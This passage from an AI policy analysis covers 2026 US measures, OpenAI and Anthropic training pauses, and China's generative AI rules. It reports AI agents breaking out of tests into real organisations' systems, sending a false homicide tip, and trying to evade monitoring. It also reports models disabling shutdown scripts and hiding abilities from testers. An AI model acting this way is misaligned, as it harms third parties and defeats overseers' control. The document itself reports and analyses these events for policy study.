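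A task force can't back up the warning with fines unless a law lets it. Clayton may instead allow the industry to set up its own body to write safety standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). In July officials had considered a regulator modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that supervises American stockbrokers. FINRA can discipline brokers because securities law in effect requires them to join. Without a similar law, an AI version could bind only the companies that chose to join.

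On 16 October, federal agencies also published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and testing. They advised developers to limit agents' access to networks and tools and to keep monitoring systems out of the agents' reach. This advice is much more relevant to the break-ins than the June order, which concerned models being prepared for release to customers.

The strongest federal power in use that autumn belonged to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. It sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic for documents about security incidents, safeguards and marketing. Lau and colleagues report that later in October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. A company that advertises safeguards it doesn't have could be breaking the law against deceptive practices, so the inquiry could give some voluntary promises legal force. Axios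 reported that the inquiry started before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, so it may not have been a response to the break-ins.

The Justice Department also created a task force, which adds no duties for developers. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes a plan to coordinate prosecutions of people, companies and foreign governments that misuse AI, while supporting innovation "without burdensome regulation".

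| Measure | Date in 2026 | What it can compel | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| New testing agreements | May | Nothing | 2 |
| Executive Order 14409 | 2 June | Action by agencies, not developers | 2 |
| Export controls on two Anthropic models | 12 to 30 June | An end to foreign access, which in practice ended all public access | 5 |
| Request to limit GPT-5.6 | 26 June to 8 July | Nothing in law | 2 |
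| Unpublished review framework | August | Nothing in law | 2 |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced 23 July | Nothing yet; audits, incident reports and emergency orders if passed | 0 in force; 5 as proposed |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced 23 July | Nothing yet; an ability to shut models down if passed | 0 in force; 4 as proposed |
| White House accord | 29 September | Nothing | 2 |
| Super Intelligence Force | 4 October | Nothing by itself | 2 |
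| FTC subpoenas | October | Documents and testimony | 3, for two companies |

### Congress by early December

None of these bills had become law by early December. In July the House Science Committee had approved 11 bills that came out of the same draft as the FRONTIER Act, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The FRONTIER Act was in a different committee. Obernolte hoped for a November hearing on it and thought the package could be ready for a vote in December. In September, 107 House Democrats asked the Speaker to cancel a recess and hold a vote on AI safeguards.

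In November, Trahan was still rewriting the FRONTIER Act. Her version would leave stricter state laws in place, expand incident reporting, and require audits of AI systems that help build their successors. She had released a summary but not the full text, and Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. On 4 December, the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus on what a final law should contain.

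Restrictions on chip sales to China were more likely to pass. The leaders of both parties in the House supported adding them to the annual defence bill after a scandal involving the chief executive of Nvidia and a suspected Chinese intelligence agent (Lau et al.). As they had after the release of DeepSeek R1, members of Congress found it easier to agree on limiting China than on limiting American developers. The House version of the bill also contained an AI incident-reporting programme, but only for the Pentagon.

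More than two dozen House members formed an AI safety caucus that plans to respond quickly when systems malfunction. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) lists investigations that Democrats have promised once they control both chambers in January 2027. Committees will then be able to demand documents and testimony from developers without Trump's approval, which a law would require.

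### Fast action and unstable strength

The executive branch moved much faster than in 2023. Biden signed his order 11 months after ChatGPT's release. Even with the postponement, Trump signed his about two months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and the export controls followed ten days later. Officials acted without waiting for Congress, and the measure that stopped a model used a power Commerce already had.

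The strength of the response was far less stable than its speed. The strongest federal constraint rose from 2 to 5 on 12 June and returned to 2 on 30 June. At the example persistence of ρ = 0.94 a month, it would still have been about 4.8 after those 18 days. A forecaster who recorded the level only on the last day of each month could have missed the export controls, so estimates of how quickly executive measures decay need daily dates.

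The White House responded less strongly to the break-ins than it had to Mythos Preview, although the models had now attacked real organisations. If policy simply followed measured danger, the accord would have been stricter than the June measures, but Crowell & Moring thought the White House had apparently gone "in the other direction".

One explanation is that officials had no convenient tool. Export controls can stop a company from giving foreigners access to a model, but they do little about an unreleased model that escapes a test inside the company. Developers had also voluntarily started pausing some of their work, which made government action seem less urgent. Trump also saw the industry as important to the stock market and to competition with China. These explanations are hard to separate, but they all suggest that the type of danger matters as well as its size. In the response function,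 receptiveness (P) may be high when the danger is foreign hackers using an American model and low when it is an American model that its own developer can't control.

### Danger or hostility to Anthropic

The encouraging interpretation of what happened in June is that test evidence of danger finally changed policy. An administration that had campaigned against AI regulation saw test results, created a process based on further testing, and twice delayed access to powerful models. Mythos came before the change, officials cited it as a reason, and the change can't be explained by a new president or party taking office.

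The sceptical interpretation is that the administration was punishing a company it disliked. The Pentagon had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February and was trying to label it a "supply chain risk". In May the Pentagon signed agreements with eight companies, not including Anthropic, to use AI on classified networks. In a June memorandum, the president told agencies to end contracts with suppliers that repeatedly limit lawful government use of their products, and many people thought the memorandum was aimed at Anthropic.

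Hostility toward Anthropic can't fully explain the government's actions. The warning about Fable 5 reportedly came from Amazon, a major Anthropic investor with little reason to want the company's best model banned. The NSA reportedly kept its access to Mythos. The government also held back GPT-5.6, although OpenAI's president was a leading donor to a campaign for the light federal rules that the White House wanted. Even Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

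Hostility between the White House and Anthropic could still explain why Anthropic got an order and OpenAI a request. But the companies' responses could also explain it, because Anthropic had refused to withdraw its models, while OpenAI agreed to limit its release. To tell these explanations apart, we would need a case where a company on good terms with the White House refused or where Anthropic agreed, and neither happened in June.

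The FTC inquiry is also ambiguous. The agency had sent subpoenas to both OpenAI and Anthropic, but its demand for testimony from Anthropic executives looks odd because the best-known break-in was OpenAI's. Anthropic warned investors that it would probably face "disproportionate government scrutiny", but this is weak evidence because companies selling shares have a legal reason to list every risk they can identify.

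The exemption for open models is stronger evidence against the encouraging interpretation than anything that happened to Anthropic. Nobody can recall weights once they have been downloaded, as with R1, so a policy based only on measured danger would examine open models at least as carefully as closed ones before release. Instead, the framework exempts open models, including Chinese ones, whatever their hacking ability. More than 20 companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, had asked the administration in July to preserve access to such models.

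The administration therefore seems to have acted because the models were dangerous, but politics and the powers it already had explain much of whom it acted against and how hard. A forecaster who expects a similar response to the next dangerous model should first ask whether its weights are open, whether its developer will comply when asked, and whether the danger looks like a foreign threat.

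## Training pauses and withheld releases by developers in 2026

While the US government relied mostly on voluntary measures, OpenAI and Anthropic paused parts of training, halted some tests and kept two models from the public. Anthropic took its steps after February 2026, when it dropped its pledge to pause.

### The incidents from July to October

According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test in July and into the systems of Hugging Face and four other services that OpenAI did not name. The disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,000 of its own test runs, and on 30 July it reported that Claude models had broken into three organisations. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists similar cases at Meta and Google. Google's model had broken into three companies in May, but Google disclosed this only in September, after the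 Wall Street Journal asked about it.

Later incidents went beyond tests of hacking ability. On 20 September, an OpenAI research model gained limited internet access during training. In October, Anthropic revealed that its agents had tried to apply for visas on a State Department website and had sent a false homicide tip to Philadelphia (Lau and colleagues). By 23 October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026).

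Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the first break-ins suggest the models were trying to complete their assigned tests rather than pursue goals of their own. Anthropic reached a similar view in its preliminary investigation. It blamed a misconfigured test environment, but also found that its models had been willing to do harm to finish a narrow task.

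### What the developers stopped

| Action | Trigger | Lag | Scope | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic limits Mythos Preview | Its hacking ability | None; limited from its announcement in April | Selected organisations only | The public had Fable 5, a later model with safeguards, by June |
| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning | Hugging Face break-in; early evidence about Astra | Probably two weeks or less from 21 July | Latest models meant for release | Two weeks |
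| OpenAI holds its largest planned run | Same | Start date not public | One large training run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic halts hacking tests | Its own break-ins | Announced with them on 30 July | Outside tests of unreleased models; briefly, internal ones | Resumed by 31 August |
| Anthropic pauses training environments | Same | Within a month | Higher-risk environments | Several weeks; some still paused on 31 August |
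| OpenAI's broader pause | Internet access on 20 September | About a day at most | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Concern about unauthorised behaviour | Announced 28 September, before release | Public release | Still withheld on 18 November |
| Anthropic delays its next model | No incident, by its account | None to measure | The first stage of training | November to at least January |

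OpenAI's August pause applied to reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives no start date for the two-week pause, but if it had ended when the company announced it on 18 August, it must have started by 4 August. Smaller training runs continued. OpenAI said its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays" to its research, but gave no figure.

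OpenAI had two simultaneous reasons to slow down, the break-in and concern about Astra, an unreleased model that had played no part in it. On 7 August OpenAI said that Astra might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Work on Astra then had to meet stricter security rules before it could continue. After the largest run restarted on 28 August, OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experiments.

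Anthropic took some of its most burdensome steps before anyone had disclosed a break-in. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in April the company froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month. Staff found problems in more than 10% of the environments in use, including tasks that a model could pass by cheating. The company also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped building most new features. Around the same time, Anthropic said it would not release Mythos to the public, according to Gizmodo. In June, access widened to more than 150 organisations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*.

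OpenAI's broader training pause lasted 11 days by the company's own count, which ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes. Training resumed on 1 October, so the pause began on 20 September, the day of the incident. OpenAI announced the pause on 25 September and its return to training on 23 October, so anyone who relied on its announcements could have thought the pause lasted four weeks. The company said it would not resume training the model involved in the incident (Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026)).

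OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra for longer. Researchers at the company had raised safety concerns about the model, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, still listed withholding it among the company's safety measures.

Anthropic's delay in November was the longest announced pause in training. The company postponed pretraining, the expensive first stage in which a model acquires most of its general abilities. Smaller research projects continued and would make up some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Anthropic said it would extend the delay if its security wasn't good enough by January. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models (Scripps News).

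Even this delay was only about a quarter as long as the joint pause requested in the March 2023 open letter, and in 2026 each company chose its own dates and scope.

### Calls to slow down together

In July, some of Anthropic's senior leaders and many of its employees signed a letter asking for more coordination on the pace of AI development. A later lawsuit quotes a document about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. That document is probably the July letter.

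*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a November essay in which Dario Amodei describes that pressure. He wrote that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If a company is three months ahead, a six-week delay uses up nearly half of its lead. If all its competitors also wait six weeks, it keeps its lead, so a company might support a collective slowdown but refuse to slow down alone.

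Amodei had called for such a slowdown on 12 September, in his first essay on pacing the frontier. He also committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access to its systems from inside the company. Responses to the essay came the same day:

- Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and matched the commitment on evaluators.
- Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (also known as xAI) and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay but made no similar commitment.

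The matched commitment covered inspection and did not oblige either company to train more slowly, so even these two companies had not agreed on a pace. An evaluator inside a company could still make a later agreement easier to check.

Meta remained outside this group. It signed the White House accord in September, but the accord doesn't cover the pace of development, so signing it is poor evidence that Meta wanted to slow down. If the other developers slowed down without Meta, Meta could catch up. Anthropic cited the same kind of weakness when it dropped its pledge.

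Chinese developers were also outside the group. In his essay, Amodei was open about wanting to widen America's lead over China, and the state newspaper China Daily objected that a global safety framework without China was "not quite global" (Tom's Hardware).

Six days after the essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make subscriptions less valuable, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The plaintiffs accept that AI may need to slow down for safety, but they object to competitors arranging it among themselves.

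The plaintiffs will have to show an agreement, and four executives publicly praising the same idea may not amount to one. Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver to let companies discuss safety. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption to begin. Whatever the court decides, the suit makes coordinated restraint legally riskier than a pause by one company, although a company that pauses alone loses its lead.

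OpenAI and Anthropic still acted on their own after the lawsuit. OpenAI paused two days after it was filed, and Anthropic delayed its next model in November. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that on 30 November Amodei also asked for a law that would block the training or release of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved. Such a law would also bind Meta and would not depend on an agreement between competitors.

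### Whether written commitments predicted the pauses

Anthropic's conduct does not match its written policy well. After removing its pledge to pause, the company restricted a model, halted tests and delayed training. Amodei did not attribute the November delay to either of the two situations in which Anthropic promises a delay under its revised framework. He said that Anthropic wanted to hold itself to a higher standard.

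The old pledge may still have had value. It applied to models that could cause catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, while the summer pauses dealt mainly with faulty test and training environments. Anthropic might have taken the same steps under either version of the pledge, though the old one might have required a longer delay.

OpenAI's framework was a better guide to the Astra slowdown. OpenAI slowed work on the model when it thought Astra might be at the Critical level, as the framework's rules on development would suggest. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests this may have been the first time a frontier developer committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber concerns. But the framework's capability thresholds would not have led a forecaster to expect the September pause, which followed a containment failure. These texts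 are better evidence of which dangers a company is watching than of when it will stop.

### Repairs, lawsuits, investors and reputation

The need to repair security explains most of the summer and September pauses. Both companies stopped the work that had exposed outside systems, or work with similar risks, and restarted it after adding protections. OpenAI kept smaller runs going and let individual projects resume as each met its new rules. Even a company that cared only about itself would have good reason to pause and add protections, since a model that can escape a test may also damage its developer's own systems.

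If the companies paused to make repairs, the pauses are weak evidence of whether a company would stop for a danger it didn't know how to fix. They ended within weeks because the companies believed they had found adequate fixes. An unsolved problem in controlling a model could require a much longer pause with no clear end date. OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of a willingness to wait.

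Fear of legal trouble would lead developers to behave in much the same way. Breaking into another organisation's computers can lead to lawsuits or prosecution, and the Federal Trade Commission was already investigating the industry. The export controls of June had also shown developers what the government might do if they refused to restrict a model. But fear of legal trouble over break-ins can't explain why Anthropic limited Mythos Preview in April, three months before the first disclosure.

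Anthropic's stock offering is harder to assess. The company filed publicly on 26 October, went public on 19 November and announced the delay 11 days later. It raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record (Ortutay), so it had strong reasons to look safe to regulators and fast to investors. A delay would make it look safer but slower. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* reports that the shares had fallen below their offering price the week before the announcement, which was an odd time to announce a delay if the aim was to please investors.

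The offering could still have influenced the timing in another way. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "recently decided" on a delay that began in November, but he didn't specify whether it decided before the shares went on sale. Investor pressure may also have limited what the company did. Its 14-day wait before using new models for AI research is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends (UNN).

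Concern for reputation probably explains the announcements better than the pauses. Anthropic has long presented itself as the careful developer, and OpenAI needed to reassure people after the break-ins. A company that wanted only good publicity could have announced something less disruptive than pausing training of its best models for 11 days. But nobody outside OpenAI can say how much the pause disrupted its work, because engineers may have had other things to do while training was off.

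### How much rests on the companies' word

Outsiders can tell that a company hasn't released a model, but not whether it is training one. The evidence is therefore stronger for the withheld releases than for the pauses, whose dates and scope come almost entirely from OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies also decided which incidents to disclose and when, so a forecaster could miss a lot during a silence like Google's, which lasted four months.

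Some of the developers' disclosures were embarrassing, which makes them more believable. Anthropic admitted that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. Its more flattering claims need more caution, such as its suspicion that its work on training environments prevented worse incidents. Its evidence is a model it deliberately trained on 80 flawed environments, which attacked outside systems and tried to evade monitoring in simulations. Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree. The experiment suggests that flawed training can cause such behaviour, but it can't show how many real incidents the April freeze prevented.

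Outside checks were only beginning. METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that evaluates AI safety, reported in October that a pilot review had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had repaired all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs (The Straits Times). According to Lau and colleagues, The New York Times had reported in September that OpenAI executives dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of testing to keep releases on schedule. If that report is right, some employees had seen the danger before the pauses, but it took public incidents to make OpenAI slow down.

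## China's rules on generative AI

Chinese developers did not join the 2026 calls to slow down, but they had worked under binding rules for three years. China's main regulation on generative AI took effect in August 2023, less than nine months after ChatGPT's launch and before President Biden signed his executive order on AI. Its main purpose was to control what chatbots tell the public.

### The rules before ChatGPT

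The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), China's internet regulator, was already writing rules for generated content in January 2022. The rules cover "deep synthesis", a Chinese term for text, images, audio and video that AI creates or alters. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) traces them to face-swap videos that caught the public's attention. Technology companies persuaded officials to avoid the more ominous word "deepfakes".

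The CAC and two ministries signed the rules on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and the rules took effect on 10 January 2023. Providers must watermark generated content, add a visible label if it could mislead people, and review users' prompts and the results. Companies that supply the technology must also enter their algorithms in a government registry that an earlier regulation on recommendation algorithms created.

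These rules can't be a response to ChatGPT, but they help explain how quickly China responded to it. The regulator already had a registry, a legal basis and some experience dealing with AI companies.

### The April draft and the final text

The CAC published draft measures on generative AI on 11 April 2023, 132 days after ChatGPT's launch. Six weeks later, on 23 May, it approved a much softer text, which it published in July. The table compares the draft, as translated by Huang, Toner and colleagues in *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023), with the final text in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

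| Subject | April draft | Final measures |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Research, development and use of products, and services to the public | Services to the public only |
| Assessment before launch | All public services | Services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people |
| Accuracy of answers | Must be "true and accurate" | "Effective measures" to increase accuracy |
| Training data | Provider must be able to ensure its accuracy and objectivity | "Effective measures" to improve them |
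| Prohibited answers | Retraining within three months to prevent a repeat | Removal, correction and a report to the authorities, with no fixed deadline for retraining |
| Users' identity | Real names required | No such clause |
| Profiling of users | Banned | No explicit ban |
| Political content | Must reflect core socialist values; no subversion or separatism | Must uphold those values; similar bans, plus harm to the nation's image |
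| Penalties of its own | Fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan; suspension or termination | Suspension |

Some of these changes matter less than they seem to. The largest fine in the draft was only about $14,000, and penalties under other laws still apply. The draft's real-name clause relied on an existing cybersecurity law, which remained in force. The narrower scope matters more, because the measures no longer apply to a company developing a model, however capable, until it offers a service to the public.

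The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, attributes the softer text to a weak economy and the fear of falling behind the United States. China's economy grew by only 3.1% in 2022, and that October the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China. ChatGPT then showed that Chinese developers were behind. Scholars objected to the draft, and Baidu, which had released a limited version of its chatbot a month before the draft came out, quietly lobbied for changes.

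The final text supports this explanation. The draft's single article on promoting innovation became three, and the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, signed second, after the CAC. *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* (Sun and Zeng) also links several changes to comments from companies and legal experts. Youth unemployment, an often-cited sign of economic trouble, peaked at 21.3% in June 2023, too late to influence the text, which the CAC had already approved.

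Some changes to the draft would have been necessary even in a booming economy, because no developer could guarantee that all of a chatbot's answers and training data were true. Asia Society's *China’s Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* calls the draft "a makeshift effort" to assert control, so the regulator was partly fixing a rushed text. But technical difficulty can't explain why the regulator dropped the fines or the ban on profiling users.

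The political clause barely changed, although it is also hard for a chatbot to obey perfectly. Economic pressure therefore weakened the duties that officials cared about less.

### How a service gets approval

A company that wants to launch a chatbot in China goes through roughly four steps:

1. It assesses the service's security, following standards from a technical committee called TC260.
2. It files the service with the provincial office of the CAC, and separately files the algorithm with the national CAC. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, call this a "dual filing" requirement.
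3. Officials check the service. According to the Carnegie Endowment, specialised CAC teams concentrate on whether it answers politically sensitive questions acceptably.
4. The national CAC completes the filing and publishes it. The company must then display the model's name and filing number.

Under TC260's 2024 standard, for example, a developer draws at least 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. On questions from another bank, the model must refuse at least 95% of those it should not answer. It must also refuse no more than 5% of the questions it should answer, so a developer can't pass by making the model refuse everything.

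Digital Policy Alert explains that an app that only calls an already filed model needs a simpler registration with a local office. The more demanding filing process therefore applies mainly to companies that offer their own models.

In practice, filing works much like a licence. Sun and Zeng cite a report that eleven companies had "received approval" by 4 September 2023, less than three weeks after the measures took effect. The total then grew quickly. The figures below come from Cui (2025), MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) and the notice *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) from the regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China.

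| End of month | Services with a completed filing |
|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 |
| August 2024 | 188 |
| December 2024 | 302 |
| December 2025 | 748 |
| August 2026 | 1,112 |
| October 2026 | 1,245 |

Local offices had registered another 955 apps by the end of October 2026. ABC Color warns that the number of filings doesn't equal the number of models or companies. The notice doesn't include how many applications were refused, so the rising total can't show whether the tests became easier or more companies applied.

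The measures rate a 5 on the 0 to 5 scale because regulators can keep a service from launching and can suspend it later. The April draft would also have rated a 5, so the scale reflects almost none of what the CAC softened in those six weeks.

The tests have lasting effects on the models. Research described by the Jamestown Foundation found that some companies using a DeepSeek model outside China tried to remove its bias towards the Chinese Communist Party, but did not always succeed.

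### Labels and human-like services

Later rules also deal with AI's effects on the public. In March 2025 regulators adopted labelling rules that took effect that September. The rules require visible notices on AI-generated content and hidden labels in the file's metadata. They are more an extension of the 2022 watermarking duties than a reaction to any new model.

In December 2025 China proposed rules for chatbots that behave like people. *Artificial Intelligence*, a timeline by the German research institute MERICS, describes their purpose as protecting children from content that encourages gambling, violence or other harmful behaviour. The rules took effect on 15 July 2026. The South China Morning Post reported that month that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable human-like custom agents in advance, so the rules affected products before anyone had enforced them. The CAC's notice lists one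 human-like service among the 133 filings completed in September and October.

### The deferred AI law

These regulations were meant to lead to broader legislation. By early 2024 China was debating a comprehensive national AI law, and the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences had already written a model proposal. Sun and Zeng note that the proposal did not appear to be limited to services offered to the public. A law based on it could have covered models that companies develop and use internally.

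The government instead delayed the law and continued to add narrower rules. The Carnegie Endowment sees the delay as part of the same shift towards growth that softened the 2023 measures. Like Britain, China held off on an expected law rather than repealing an existing one.

Because of this delay, China's filing system does not cover models that are still in training or testing. That gap became important in 2026 because some of the models behind the American break-ins were still at that stage.

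### Speed and persistence

| Measure | Time from ChatGPT's launch |
|---|---|
| China's draft measures | 4 months |
| China's final measures in force | 8½ months |
| Biden's executive order signed | 11 months |
| EU duties on general-purpose models | 32 months |

China's political system partly explains the short lag, since the CAC and six other agencies could issue the measures without a legislative vote. But Sheehan argues that Chinese AI rules are not simply orders from the top, and that mid-level officials, academics, journalists and companies did most of the work on the earlier regulations. Existing rules may have shortened the lag as much as central power did.

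The measures have also been in force for more than three years, whereas at the example persistence of ρ = 0.94 a month, only about 9% of a response would remain after 39 months. This is weak evidence that Chinese rules are especially durable, because they have never faced a change of ruling party like the one that ended Biden's order. The closest equivalent would be a change of priorities within the Party, and the one in 2023 weakened the measures before they took effect.

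The biggest problem with adding China to the American and European episodes is that its regulators were mostly responding to a different danger. A Carnegie Endowment paper (2023) identifies information control as a central goal of the rules on recommendation algorithms, deep synthesis and generative AI. Zou and Zhang likewise find that the 2023 measures focus particularly on the risks of content in public services. In the response function, the signal S was largely a threat to the Party's control of information. China's fast response to that threat is weak evidence of how fast it would react to a model that could help make a biological weapon.

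### Whether catastrophic risk has entered Chinese policy

Official language has changed considerably since 2024. That July, the Party's leadership called for a system to supervise AI safety. In early 2025, sixteen Chinese companies announced commitments similar to those made in Seoul, and the China AI Safety and Development Association, a counterpart to the Western safety institutes, opened during the Paris summit. President Xi Jinping told senior officials that AI could bring unprecedented risks.

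TC260 has also published an AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. Version 1.0 set out principles and a classification of risks, according to DLA Piper's *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024). Version 2.0 added principles for grading the risks by severity (SESEC, *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*).

The newest version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), is much more explicit about loss of control. It warns that AI systems are starting to improve themselves and that this could outpace people's ability to control them. It also describes reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts, hid their abilities from testers, or broke out of test environments into real systems. It recommends work on shared rules for catastrophic risk.

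The framework came out 60 days after Hugging Face disclosed its break-in, but a new version was due that month anyway. The yearly schedule may still have helped, because officials already had a document they could update with new evidence.

Sceptics can point out that the framework is guidance, rated a 2, while the binding system still tests mainly for unacceptable content. The framework also calls innovation the "first priority" and lists foreign export controls among AI's security risks. In The New York Times' *Move Fast, but Obey the Rules*, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment says China's rules focus more on information control and data protection than California's law does, which makes companies plan for loss of control or mass deaths.

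The institutions are also unsettled. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, called the new association a pivotal moment but expected it to face substantial domestic challenges. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* expected another organisation to replace the association as China's main vehicle for AI safety governance.

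The best evidence that the concern is reaching binding policy comes from China's policy on AI agents. In May 2026 three agencies named "operational loss of control" as a risk and told developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. China has also started drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety, according to Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'*. On 1 September a senior CAC official warned about models that escape test environments and attack real systems.

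If the final standard requires developers to test for such behaviour before release, catastrophic risk will have moved from guidance into the binding rules. A standard limited to permissions and data protection would support the sceptics. Some of the concern is about foreign technology. China's state security minister warned in September that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could threaten Chinese infrastructure. China could respond by improving its defences without placing any new limits on Chinese models.

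### After DeepSeek's success

The Carnegie Endowment proposes that Chinese AI policy moves in cycles. Leaders tighten control when they feel technologically strong, as they did from 2020 to 2022, and favour growth when they feel weak. On this view, the confidence that returned with DeepSeek R1 should have brought stricter rules, but the economy was still fragile. Venture capital funding for Chinese AI start-ups fell by almost half in the first quarter of 2025 compared with a year earlier.

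Controls on DeepSeek itself tightened somewhat. Provincial officials reportedly screened its potential investors, and some employees reportedly surrendered their passports. These controls protected a valuable company and its secrets but did not make its models safer for the public.

R1 seems to have changed the general rules for AI models much less than it changed how the state treats its leading AI company. The labelling rules came two months after R1 but continued older policy. Completed filings rose from 238 in 2024 to 446 in 2025, which is evidence against a broad crackdown.

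ChatGPT affected Chinese regulation more than R1 did. It strengthened the case against strict rules in China, as R1 did in Washington. Beijing still kept its power to block services, because the Party valued what that power protected as much as it valued growth.

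## What the episodes can and cannot calibrate

China's regulators were mostly responding to a different danger, so forecasters have to take most of their numbers for frontier AI from the United States. The table gives the strongest federal response to each of the five episodes. The levels in brackets are based only on constraints on frontier developers.

| Episode | Trigger | Peak federal response | Lag | Duration | President's party | Danger officials named |
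|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT and the 2023 wave | A free chatbot, then GPT-4 and public warnings | Executive Order 14110 (3) | 11 months | 448 days | Democratic | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, fraud |
| Reasoning models | o1 and o3 | None (0) | – | – | Democratic, then Republican from January 2025 | None |
| DeepSeek R1 | A cheap, open Chinese model | Licences for exports of an Nvidia chip (0) | 3 months | About 3 months | Republican | Spying, Chinese competition |
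| Claude Mythos Preview | Hacking ability in tests | Export controls on two later Anthropic models (5) | About 2 months | 18 days | Republican | Foreign attackers using American models |
| Agent break-ins | Attacks on real organisations during tests | White House accord (2) | 75 days | Still in place in early December | Republican | Dangerous abilities, unauthorised access |

Several entries depend on judgement. The first lag would fall from 11 months to under 8 if GPT-4 was the real trigger. The export controls followed a jailbreak of Fable 5, so they count as a response to Mythos Preview only if officials were so nervous because of Mythos Preview's hacking ability. Without the controls, the Mythos row would drop from 5 to 2, because the June executive order placed no duties on developers. The break-ins row would rise to 3 if the Federal Trade Commission's subpoenas were a response to the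 break-ins, which is doubtful.

### Testing four explanations

If policy follows measured capability, the largest gains should bring the strongest measures. If it follows public attention, the most talked-about episodes should. If it depends on the governing coalition, Democratic presidents should constrain developers and Republican ones should not. If it responds to demonstrated security threats, officials should act when a test or an attack shows that a model can do serious harm.

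| Episode | Capability | Salience | Coalition | Security threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT and the 2023 wave | Unclear | Fits | Fits | Against |
| Reasoning models | Against | Fits | Unclear | Unclear |
| DeepSeek R1 | Fits | Against | Fits | Unclear |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Fits | Against | Against | Fits |
| Agent break-ins | Against | Against | Fits | Against |

Capability does not explain the reaction to the reasoning models, which brought a larger gain on Epoch AI's index than GPT-4 did but no new federal duty. It also does not explain the reaction to the break-ins. The White House imposed export controls on models less capable than Astra in June 2026, but settled for a voluntary accord in September, the month OpenAI rated Astra as Critical in cybersecurity.

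Three rows of the table count against salience as an explanation. DeepSeek's app overtook ChatGPT in Apple's store and set off a record stock market loss, but American developers got no new duties. Mythos Preview, which the public couldn't use, led to the strongest measure in the table. The break-ins came in an election year when most Americans already thought AI was moving too fast, but the response was weaker than in June. Someone defending the salience explanation could point to officials' attention instead of the public's, but without an independent measure of that attention the argument is circular, as it was for the policy retreat.

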